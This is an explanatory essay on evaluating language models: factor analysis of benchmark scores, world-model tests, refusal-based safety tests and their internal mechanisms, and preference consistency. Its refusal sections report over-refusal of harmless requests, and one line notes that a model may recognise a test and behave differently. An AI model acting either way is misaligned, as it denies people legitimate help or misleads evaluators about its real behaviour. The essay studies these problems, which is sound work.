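Most of this advice is about whether the questions are a good sample of the ability, but two recommendations also bear on how a system works. Contamination checks separate a model that works out an answer from one that has memorised it, and error analysis can show what a model is sensitive to. Bean and colleagues apply both to GSM8K. They consider it generally valid for grade-school maths, but models do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, so part of the rise in scores probably came from exposure to the test. GSM8K's makers did no error analysis, although other researchers have since sorted the errors into types and used them to improve models.

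### From many scores to a few factors

Another traditional check on a test's validity is whether its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same thing. Psychologists use factor analysis to check this across many tests at once, and since 2023 several groups have applied it to language models, with the models in place of human test-takers.

Suppose that many models take three tests, and that the researcher rescales each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The simplest version of factor analysis assumes that

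score of model i on test j = λ_j × F_i + e_ij

Here F_i is model i's level on a hidden factor, which also has a variance of 1. The loading λ_j measures how strongly test j reflects the factor. The remainder e_ij is specific to that test, and the method assumes that it is unrelated to the factor and to the remainders of the other tests. Under these assumptions, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 produce correlations of 0.72 between the first and second tests, 0.63 between the first and third, and 0.56 between the second and third. The square of each loading is the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 81, 64 and 49 per cent for the three tests, or 65 per cent on average.

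With more tests, one factor rarely fits the scores so well, and the researcher has to decide whether to add another. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used scores for 29 models on 27 tasks and settled on three factors, which together accounted for 82 per cent of the variance. They called the factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning, and concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic".

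Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the poor statistical fit, and they got a similar result from a second method that copes better with small samples. There is still very little evidence for the reasoning factor, because it mostly reflects a gap between two of the 29 models and the rest. In the published factor scores, two closely related OpenAI models from 2022 score 3.58 and 3.11, the next model scores 1.04, and most of the others are slightly below zero. The top two account for more than three-quarters of the variation in the factor.

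Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 newer models on 10 widely used benchmarks. They needed only one factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

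Larger samples are not converging on a single factor. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors across 60 models and 44 tasks, though they don't claim that eight is the one correct number. The number depends on the tasks, since adding a second test of legal reading can turn variance that was specific to the first into a shared factor. It also depends on the rule for when to stop adding factors. Maimon and colleagues relied partly on a threshold of 85 per cent of the variance, which a single factor explaining 75 per cent would not meet.

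Researchers also partly choose what the factors are, because, as Maimon and colleagues note, the data determine the loadings only up to rotation. If two factors, comprehension and reasoning, account for a set of scores, a researcher could instead use overall ability and the difference between reasoning and comprehension, and predict exactly the same correlations. The correlations therefore can't show whether language models have separate comprehension and reasoning abilities or one general ability plus a leaning towards one of the two. Researchers pick the version that is easiest to interpret.

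### The size of the model

Language models vary enormously in size, which is usually measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the logarithm of a model's size correlates with all three factors, at 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the usual factor analyses ignore the effect of model size on scores, so the capabilities they extract often stand in for size. Factor analysis comes from the study of people, who have no equivalent of a parameter count that predicts their results on nearly every test. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some measurement error. On results from a large public leaderboard, it fits better than ordinary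 factor analysis and removes a dominant factor that seems to have been a proxy for size. It also predicts scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than an approach based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a language model's performance to its size.

Size can't be the whole explanation, since training methods matter too. Burnell and colleagues found that models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. A general factor may still help predict a new model's score on an untried benchmark. But the effects of size and training both suggest that the factor reflects how developers build models, and it may reflect nothing about any one model's internal structure.

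### Two modules that share nothing

An invented case makes the point exactly. A developer sells four versions of the office assistant, each with two modules. One module totals invoices and the other drafts letters. They have no parameters in common, and neither receives anything from the other. Both get better with more training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training:

| Training compute | Invoice score | Letter score |
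|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 |
| 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 100 | 70 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 85 | 90 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points for invoices and 20 for letters, so the two scores correlate perfectly across the four versions. A single factor accounts for all of the variance, more than in any of the real studies. Yet if the developer deletes the invoice module from the largest version, its invoice score collapses and its letter score stays at 90. The factor is real and can help a buyer choose a version, but it describes differences among the four versions as a group, which result from how much compute the developer paid for in each.

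Factor analysis can miss a shared mechanism as well as produce a factor when no mechanism is shared. Suppose all four versions had another component that reads digits, and both modules relied on it. Deleting it would ruin the invoices and any letter that mentions a price. But if it works equally well in every version, it contributes nothing to the differences between them, so factor analysis can't detect it.

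Scores could be somewhat more informative if evaluators held training data and compute fixed. They might train fifty copies of an assistant, each from different random initial weights, and test every copy on invoices and letters. If separate modules handle the two tasks, initial weights that help with invoices should not affect letters, so the correlation between the two scores should be close to zero. If one module handles both, copies that do well on one task should tend to do well on the other. Published leaderboards don't allow such a controlled comparison because their models differ in size, data and training method. Better data, for example, could improve two separate modules together and make their scores correlate.

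Haznitrama and colleagues take the single factor to mean that many benchmarks measure the same underlying construct. That is fair if it means that the benchmarks rank models in nearly the same order. Their experiments are better evidence about how models work, because they change the conditions for one model at a time. In one test, a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. People find it hard to remember which boxes they have opened, but do almost perfectly with a written record. The models were given the full record throughout, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. Adding a text description to the picture raised GPT-5's score from 0.631 to 0.989, although the description gave no new information about the boxes. The difficulty was evidently in using what the picture showed, which correlations between benchmarks would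 not have revealed.

### The taxi map

Comparing a model's answers across related inputs can reveal more about its internal structure. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) used such comparisons to test whether a network's driving directions fitted any coherent street map.

Researchers trained networks similar to language models on taxi trips through Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "southeast". The networks never saw a map. After training, nearly every move they produced was legal at the intersection where the taxi would have been, and a probe could usually read the taxi's current intersection from the networks' activations. By these measures, the networks appeared to have learned the streets.

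Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns, to explain why legal moves are weak evidence that a program keeps track of the board. If the board is tall, columns rarely fill up, so almost any move is legal. A program that picked columns at random would score close to 100 per cent.

Their better tests come from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about machines with a finite number of states. Two histories lead such a machine to the same state, as far as its behaviour is concerned, exactly when they allow the same continuations. For a taxi with a fixed destination, the state is its current intersection. This gives two things to check:

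- Suppose that one route goes north and then east, another goes east and then north, and both end at the same corner. Whatever can legally follow one route can legally follow the other, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both.
- If two routes end at different corners, some series of moves will usually be possible from one corner and not from the other. The network should accept it in one case and reject it in the other.

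The networks often failed these checks, even though their individual moves were almost always legal. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by a network's directions. It included streets that don't exist, some at physically impossible angles and some that had to pass over other streets to connect. When the researchers forced detours on a network that normally navigated almost perfectly, roughly a third of its trips went wrong at a detour rate of only one per cent.

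A network trained on random wandering did much better on the new tests than one trained on shortest routes, presumably because it had seen many more odd ways of reaching each corner. Both networks almost always produced legal moves, so the difference between them could not have shown up in the usual score.

These tests can support a conclusion about structure from outputs alone because they compare answers that would have to agree if a particular structure produced them, as Kumar and colleagues did with GPT-3's sums. The evaluator needn't know which of two conflicting answers is wrong. A benchmark marks each answer separately, so its score doesn't support such a conclusion. The failures in the taxi test rule out a network that tracks only the taxi's position and destination on a single map and bases every move on them.

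The failures have several possible explanations. The network might have a fairly accurate map but sometimes track its position incorrectly, or it might have separate local rules that work on common routes. Passing the test would not have shown that the network stores a single map, because the theorem recovers only the smallest machine that behaves in a given way. The result is also consistent with Richens and colleagues' proof about world models, because that proof applies to agents that succeed at a wide range of goals, and these networks often failed after a small detour.

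### Orbits without gravity

A follow-up by Vafa and colleagues (2025), *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tests for internal structure by examining how a network learns new tasks. Its premise is that a network that has learned the mechanics of a domain should learn a new task there easily, and generalise from a few examples in the way those mechanics imply.

Researchers trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted future positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on a planet. Under Newton's law of gravitation, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that predicted orbits by representing masses and distances and applying that law would already have computed most of what the new task required.

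The network did badly. To find out what law its forces followed, Vafa and colleagues then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The program found formulas that bore little resemblance to Newton's and that changed with the sample of solar systems. The researchers conclude that the network behaves as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for its original task instead of one general law.

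The poor result is good evidence that the network wasn't using Newtonian mechanics in a form it could easily apply elsewhere, but weaker evidence that it had no unified method at all. Johannes Kepler's laws, which describe the planets' orbits as ellipses, predict positions very well without any notion of force. A network with a single, well-organised version of Kepler's geometry might therefore also struggle to learn forces from a few examples. The changing formulas don't rule this out, because they describe the network after further training on forces, which could have produced the patchwork. An evaluator could test for this possibility with a new task that follows from Kepler's geometry, such as giving the long axis of a planet's ellipse, and see whether the network learns it quickly and applies it consistently across solar systems.

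## Refusal-based safety tests

The designer of a refusal test decides the right response to each request in advance. Arithmetic determines the right answer when an office assistant totals invoices, but people have to decide how it should respond when somebody asks it to hide a payment. The evaluator then sorts the system's replies into refusals and answers and calculates two error rates: harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the system answers, and over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

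### Scoring the two errors

Suppose a test for the office assistant contains 100 harmful requests, such as recording a payment to an invented supplier as printing costs, and 100 harmless ones, such as explaining how auditors spot invented suppliers. Four assistants might do as follows:

| Assistant | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Weighted average | Weighted harmonic mean |
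|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 100 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Refuses on keywords | 60 | 75 | 65.0 | 64.3 |
| Careful | 95 | 90 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

The assistant that refuses every request has a perfect harmful compliance rate of zero, but it is useless because its over-refusal rate is 100 per cent. A developer who published only the compliance rate could advertise it as the safest of the four.

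Evaluators who want a single ranking have to combine the two rates, and the ranking depends on the formula. Let R be the percentage of harmful requests refused and A the percentage of harmless requests answered. The weighted average in the table is (2R + A)/3, which counts R twice. It ranks the assistant that refuses everything slightly above the keyword assistant, even though the keyword assistant answers some harmless requests. The weighted harmonic mean, 3/(2/R + 1/A), drops to zero when either rate does, so the assistant that refuses everything scores zero.

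Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines both rates from five evaluations and gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out topics such as bias and manipulation, where the correct response is a matter of judgement. This makes the answer key harder to dispute, but a high score is not evidence of how a system handles disputed cases.

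Even when a test reports refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests, it can be hard to tell what has improved. Suppose one version of an assistant refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and the next version refuses 95% and 20%. The new version may be no better at telling the two kinds of request apart, even though it looks safer. In the standard model from signal detection theory, each request produces some level of suspicion, and the system refuses when that level passes a threshold. The levels for harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width. On that model, the centres of the curves are 2.5 standard deviations apart in both versions, and the new version differs only in having a lower threshold.

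Evaluators also have to classify each reply as a refusal or an answer. The simplest method is to search for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", but this misses unusual refusals and can count an apology followed by a full answer as a refusal. Many evaluators use another language model as a judge. The judge may pass a reply that contains harmful information because it also includes a warning, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

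A refusal may not come from the model, because a commercial service can include a separate filter that blocks a request regardless of what the model would have done. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their makers' services and runs openly available models locally without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to test what a determined user could obtain, but a score for a whole service is even weaker evidence about the model's internal structure than a score for the model alone.

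### What a refusal rate leaves out

*Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a research post from Claude developer Anthropic, states that a safety evaluation should measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. Refusal is only an indirect measure of this and sometimes a poor one.

A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but someone in crisis may need an empathetic reply and directions to human help. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic considers declining to engage with such a person a failure in itself. In biology and cybersecurity, it wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details that could enable harm. A grader that can only label replies as refusals or answers can't record that kind of reply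 properly. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful compliance. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for researchers applying for grants, asks for both measurements.

Single-prompt tests have a different weakness, because people often reach a harmful request gradually. In an example from the post, described by Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation shows that the user intends to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and react to the tested model's replies. The tested model fails if any of its responses is inappropriate.

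Scoring whole conversations instead of single messages can change the results considerably. If a model handled each message correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get through a five-message conversation without an error only about 90 per cent of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that accepts a false story in the second message may still accept it in the fifth, so the evaluator has to run whole conversations to measure the actual rate.

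The post also warns about contamination, which usually inflates scores. Henselmans and Libert, of the Aithos Foundation, found the opposite in two model families, Qwen 3 and Llama 3. The models broke the rule more often on a widely published safety prompt and on prompts of similar meaning and length. A single well-known prompt can therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it is, and Henselmans and Libert recommend families of unpublished prompts instead.

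Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people measure safety, but none of these objections depends on trusting its results. Most concern the choice of requests and the scoring. An evaluator who fixed all of them could measure behaviour very well and still not know how the model decides what to refuse.

### When capability passes for safety

A safety score can also rise just because models have become more capable. In their 2024 study *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues used the term for presenting such gains as safety progress, and checked how easily this could happen.

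They first gave dozens of models a capability score, the weighted combination of standard benchmark results that captured the most variation between the models. This score is much like the general factor in studies of benchmark scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking.

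Scores on many safety benchmarks were closely related to capability. These included tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, which is not surprising, since questions about common misconceptions are easier for a model with more factual knowledge. Resistance to adversarial prompts, the measure most like a refusal test, was much less closely related to capability. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hazardous knowledge.

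When scores on a safety test correlate closely with capability, the test adds little to what a capability benchmark already shows, and a developer can't use a high score as evidence that safety work produced it. The test can still have value, because more capable models may really be safer in the respect that it measures.

In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa. For each model, they subtracted the refusal rate on benign questions from the rate on sensitive ones. Across 17 safety-trained models of known size, the rank correlation between size and this difference was only 0.169. Seventeen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and size is a rough proxy for capability. Within two model families, though, the difference grew with each stage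 of training, which suggests that how a model is trained matters more than its size.

Refusal scores may be less exposed to safetywashing than scores on tests of truthfulness or ethical knowledge, because they vary with something other than general capability. Researchers have had to look at models' activations to find out what that is.

### Recognising harm and declining to help

Research from 2024 linked refusal in language models to a single direction in their activations. That direction could represent a judgement that the request is harmful, or only the decision to decline. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish between these possibilities in three open models with seven or eight billion parameters.

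Harmfulness and refusal are difficult to separate in a well-behaved model, because it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at errors, where models had accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. For example, a model might refuse a harmless question about how to "kill the lights" in a room because of its wording.

They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request, and again at the last of the formatting tokens that come between the request and the reply. At each position they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model had correctly refused, and for harmless requests that it had correctly answered. They could then score any other request by

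s = cos(h, average for refused harmful) − cos(h, average for answered harmless)

where h is the list of activations for that request, and cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. A positive score means that the request resembles the refused harmful ones more.

At the end of the request, the errors mostly grouped by content. Harmful requests scored as harmful on average even when the model accepted them, and harmless ones scored as harmless even when it refused. At the end of the formatting tokens, the errors grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse.

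The averages combine very different results from individual models. Zhao and colleagues also used the activation-based score at the end of the request to classify individual requests. It correctly classified 93.9 per cent of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59.3 per cent for Llama 3 and 54.6 per cent for Qwen 2. The results for over-refusal were more consistent. The score correctly classified at least 78 per cent of wrongly refused requests as harmless in every model, and all of them in Llama 2.

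Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction. Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the formatting. The two have little in common, with a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 would mean they were identical. Yet steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94 per cent with the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent with the refusal direction. Someone who saw only the refusals couldn't have told which direction the researchers had used.

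A test called the reply inversion task separates judging a request harmful from deciding to decline it. After each request, the model is instructed to say whether the request could cause harm, answering "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Normally, both the judgement and the decision lead to a negative reply, but in this task a judgement of harm calls for an affirmative one.

When a model is asked whether a harmless request is harmful, the correct answer is "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction made models answer "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The harmfulness direction can't simply favour words of refusal, because it made them more likely in the ordinary task and less likely in this one. It acts as if it changes the model's assessment of the request, and the reply then depends on the question asked.

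Because of this, neither error rate alone shows whether a model misjudged a request. An assistant that refuses to explain "killing the lights" may have activations that mark the request as harmless, so its developer shouldn't assume that it misunderstood the question. A harmful answer can also result from two different faults, since Zhao and colleagues found that the activations still marked the request as harmful in some successful attacks but not in others. When further training made a model accept harmful requests, its harmfulness scores for those requests barely changed. Even so, a refusal test would have correctly recorded a large change in that model's behaviour.

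Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more alike. This suggests that the models assess different risks in more varied ways, then decline through something close to a shared step. Three small models are a narrow basis for that claim, but counting refusals could not have supported it.

### How much moral content goes into a refusal

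A person who refuses to help with a fraud may be thinking about the victims, the broken trust, the law, or the danger of getting caught. Researchers can ask a similar question about a language model's refusal without attributing a conscience to the model. They can find activations that distinguish moral from neutral material and test how much of that information affects refusal.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined four open models. It calculated a direction for each of three collections of moral material by comparing activations on moral and neutral texts, and called the space these directions span the moral subspace. In OLMo-3, whose developers released versions from throughout its training, the subspace had almost reached its final form before safety training began. Later training rotated it once, by about 40 degrees, after which it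 stayed stable. The refusal direction bore only a weak resemblance to anything in the earlier model, so post-training must have built most of it.

The main experiment on OLMo-3 used 42 pairs of closely matched requests that call for opposite moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from the processing of one request into the processing of the other, and measured how far this moved the model's internal signals for refusal and for moral judgement. He then copied only the part of the activations that lay along k moral directions, and calculated

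transfer = effect of copying k moral directions ÷ effect of copying everything

| Moral directions copied | Transfer to moral judgement | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Moral judgement kept responding as more moral directions were included, while refusal stopped responding after three. Even with 16 directions, about three-quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the moral subspace. A single direction for harm had a transfer of 0.33 to refusal, within the margin Reblitz-Richardson had set in advance for treating the two as equal. He concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a harm signal that lies mostly outside the moral subspace, and that it hardly uses the rest of the moral information.

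An assistant built like this might decline anything that sounds dangerous but readily help a manager take credit for a colleague's work, even if its activations represented the act as wrong. A refusal test made up of dangerous requests wouldn't reveal this gap between what the assistant represents as wrong and what it refuses to do.

The result is less firm than it looks in the table. With 42 pairs, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson bases his argument on the flat refusal figures, which appeared in both batches he tested. OLMo-3 also rarely refuses this kind of request, and declined only about 17 per cent of the most severe ones. The experiment therefore mostly measures changes in an internal signal, with few actual refusals to check them against.

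The other three models don't all follow the pattern:

| Model | Kind of evidence | What refusal appears to depend on |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | Copied activations, 42 pairs | Mainly a signal of harm |
| Llama-3.1 | Copied activations | Broad moral content: transfer is 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgement |
| Qwen2.5 | Copied activations, 19 pairs | More than the harm signal; too few pairs to tell how much more |
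| GPT-OSS | Correlation only | Mainly a signal of harm |

Llama-3.1 is an exception in that its refusals and moral judgements seem to share mechanisms. When Reblitz-Richardson intervened on its refusals, its accuracy on moral judgements fell from 75 to about 60 per cent. The same sort of intervention left accuracy almost unchanged in OLMo-3, where the two abilities seem to be largely separate.

GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning can affect whether it refuses. When Reblitz-Richardson started the reasoning with an incriminating analysis of a benign request, the model refused in all seven cases he tried. The sample is tiny, but the result is hard to reconcile with a decision fixed by the request alone.

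Two of these models could get the same score on a refusal test while using quite different information. An evaluator who had studied OLMo-3 closely would be wrong to assume that Llama-3.1's refusals worked the same way, and could not detect the difference from the models' outputs on clearly dangerous requests.

### The answer behind the refusal

Refusals can also mislead an evaluator about what a model has learned. If the office assistant declines a question, the evaluator has nothing to mark and may wrongly assume that the assistant doesn't know the answer.

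Zahraei and colleagues tested this with 864 questions from two large surveys covering 16 countries. They singled out 29 questions on subjects that safety training often targets, such as domestic violence norms and religious tolerance. For each question they compared the model's answer with the average human answer in that country:

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − human average| ÷ length of the answer scale

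If people average 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 and a model answers 3, the model's accuracy is 0.67. High accuracy means the model reports the surveyed opinions correctly, whether or not those opinions are admirable.

The effect of training is clearest in OLMo-32B, a larger relative of the model in the moral experiments, because its developers released versions from several stages of training. Over three stages, its refusal rate on the sensitive questions rose from 9.3 to 18.6 to 35.7 per cent, while its accuracy on the questions it still answered went from 0.599 to 0.670 to 0.667. Safety training therefore made the model refuse far more often without making its remaining answers less accurate.

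Zahraei and colleagues take this as a sign that training adds a filter to the output and leaves the knowledge in place. The figures fit that view, but the model also answered fewer questions. If training had damaged the model's knowledge and taught it to refuse exactly the questions it would now get wrong, accuracy on the questions it still answered could also have held steady.

To address this, Zahraei and colleagues examined the refused questions. A model that refuses still computes a score for every possible first token, including the tokens for the valid answers. They turned those scores into probabilities and calculated the average answer. Across the models, these unexpressed answers had an accuracy of 0.718 on the sensitive questions, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave. The unexpressed answers were more accurate in 19 of the 23 safety-trained models.

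The gap is small, and the comparison is uneven because the refused and answered questions differ, and because averaging over several possible answers tends to avoid the large errors that a single choice can make. But that averaging effect should appear on every kind of question, and Zahraei and colleagues found no such gap on moderately sensitive ones. The gap in average accuracy also disappeared when they widened the sensitive group to 222 questions. Relabelling the answer options changes the individual figures, so the method can't be used to determine what a model would have said to any particular question.

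Despite these doubts, the evidence supports the modest conclusion that some models refuse questions they could have answered about as well as the ones they do answer. This matters for evaluation because marking only the answers would miss how often the models refused. Of the 16 countries, Palestine had both the highest accuracy and the highest refusal rate. Safety training doesn't necessarily cause such refusals, since GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of any model tested and almost no extra refusals on the sensitive questions.

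### "I can't help" and "I don't know"

A model may decline to answer because it doesn't know the answer, rather than to avoid harm. Several earlier Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in an OpenAI test designed to provoke false statements. OpenAI took this as a sign that the models were aware of their uncertainty, though the refusals also made them less useful. A careless grader could mistake this kind of refusal for one meant to avoid harm. If someone asks an AI office assistant for a colleague's home address and it replies that it doesn't have it, the test may record a safe refusal, although the assistant might have supplied the address if it had known it.

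Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, asked whether knowledge-based and safety-based refusals share a mechanism. They built 213 sets of four matched questions, because differences in activations might otherwise reflect the topic. One template is a question about how to find a target's phone number. In one version the target is a person who doesn't exist, so the model should admit ignorance. In another it is a real private individual, whose number the model should withhold. The other two versions are similarly worded but have ordinary answers.

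The study used three open models and a retrained version of each. For both kinds of refusal, Son and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between the refused questions and their answerable counterparts, which gave one direction for ignorance and another for safety. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models, far higher than unrelated directions would have.

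Son and colleagues add that 92 to 95 per cent of each direction's length lies along a common direction halfway between them. The cosines are better evidence, because this figure is calculated from them and would be 71 per cent even for two directions at right angles.

Probes show that the overlap between the two kinds of refusal is asymmetric. A probe trained to distinguish safety refusals from answerable questions also identified refusals from ignorance with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy. A probe trained on refusals from ignorance was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals depend more heavily on the shared signal, while refusals from ignorance rely more on a signal specific to them.

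The differences become pronounced only in the last layers. There, the shared direction favours words such as "sorry" over words such as "sure", while the difference between the two directions separates words about availability and uncertainty from words about law and privacy. In steering experiments, pushing along either complete direction generally made the models refuse more, though by very different amounts in different model families. Pushing along only the part specific to one kind of refusal changed the reason the model gave. Son and colleagues describe the process as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first settles on refusing and later on the grounds.

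If that is right, the explanation attached to a refusal may form after the decision it claims to explain. The evidence for this order is suggestive at best. A reason could affect the decision in early layers without lying along the directions that separate the explanations at the end, and the probes distinguished the two kinds of refusal early on. Son and colleagues also kept only sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended, which excluded borderline questions, where the grounds for refusal might matter most.

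Still, the shared direction is some of the best evidence so far that one internal quantity serves several kinds of decision. It shows how a model declines, but leaves open whether anything equally general determines when it should. Similarly, two office workers may use the same form to reject an expense claim, one because the receipt is missing and the other because the purchase was forbidden, and the form doesn't show that they apply a common standard.

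### What refusal tests remain good for

Refusal tests are useful for answering questions about refusals. A company choosing a model for a public help desk needs to know how often the model will assist with fraud and how often it will turn away an honest customer. The tests measure both error rates for the requests they include, and show whether an update has made either worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the main purpose of fixed safety tests in general is to track known failures from one model to the next. In one of its studies, models that did better on such a test also tended to do better in real use, even though a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

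Matched requests can also show whether the assistant refuses simply because a request contains a word like "fake". If it explains how fraudsters use a "fake supplier" but declines to pay a "fake supplier", a rule that refuses whenever the word appears can't have produced both replies. The evaluator can rule this out without access to the network, but may still be unable to tell whether the refusal came from a signal of harm or a broader moral judgement.

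A larger test can support a stronger claim about behaviour. If the assistant complies with none of 100 harmful requests, its true compliance rate could easily be 2 per cent. After 300 requests without a failure, the evaluator can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. That calculation assumes that the 300 requests are a random sample of the harmful requests the assistant will face. People who want the assistant to misbehave will keep rewording their requests until one works, so it may comply with them at a much higher rate.

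## Tests of consistent choice

The coffee and paper purchases tested whether a single ranking could have produced all of an assistant's choices, given prices and a budget. Many researchers who study language models now leave out the budget and ask the model which of two things it prefers.

### From choices to scores

The theory of choice starts from two conditions. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. When both conditions hold for a finite list of options, a utility function can represent the preferences. Only the order of its numbers matters, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as scores of 100, 2 and 1.

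A language model rarely satisfies these conditions exactly. It usually draws its tokens at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Evaluators therefore repeat each question and record how often each option wins. To find out how the office assistant ranks a coffee machine, a printer and a plant, an evaluator names two of the items, labels them A and B, and asks for a one-letter answer. The evaluator swaps the labels in half the trials, because many models favour a particular position. A model that always answered "A" would then pick each item half the time, and the evaluator would record it as indifferent.

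A noise model turns these win rates into scores. In the version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each option has a bell curve of possible scores, with an average μ and a variance σ². Every comparison draws a new score for both options, and the higher one wins. The probability that x beats y is then

P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

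Suppose every variance is 0.5, which makes the square root 1. If the averages are 1.5 for the coffee machine, 0.5 for the printer and −0.5 for the plant, the assistant should choose the machine over the printer 84 per cent of the time, the printer over the plant 84 per cent, and the machine over the plant 98 per cent. An evaluator could estimate the two gaps from the first two comparisons, predict the 98 per cent, and only then ask the assistant to choose between the machine and the plant. Checking held-out choices is important because a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any answers after the fact.

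### Twenty-three models and 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method to 23 language models, 18 openly available and five commercial. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they tested only a selection, adding pairs in rounds that favoured outcomes with similar scores and few comparisons so far.

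A forced choice can't measure completeness directly, because "no preference" isn't one of the options. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a stand-in. They found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, expressed stronger preferences and kept to them more consistently when the framing changed. They acknowledge that a model could be decisive and still choose arbitrarily.

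One study tested transitivity by sampling sets of three outcomes and calculating the probability of a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Answering by coin flip would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The rate fell steeply as models became more capable, and was below 1 per cent for the largest. This result is less impressive for outcomes that are easy to rank. The list includes an asteroid strike, a gift of 10 dollars and a gift of 500,000 dollars, and a model needs very little understanding to rank those three consistently.

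The fitted scores also predicted held-out choices more accurately for more capable models. A prediction counted as correct if the option with the higher score was the one the model chose more often, whether it chose that option 55 or 95 per cent of the time.

Other experiments tested whether a model's scores do more than rank outcomes. If the scores work like the utilities in economic theory, the score for a gamble should be the average of the scores for its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models came closer to this, both for gambles with stated odds and for events whose odds the model had to estimate, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. They also wrote 20 scenarios in which a starting situation leads to a good or bad ending with some probability. Larger models tended to score the starting situations according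 to their likely endings, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.
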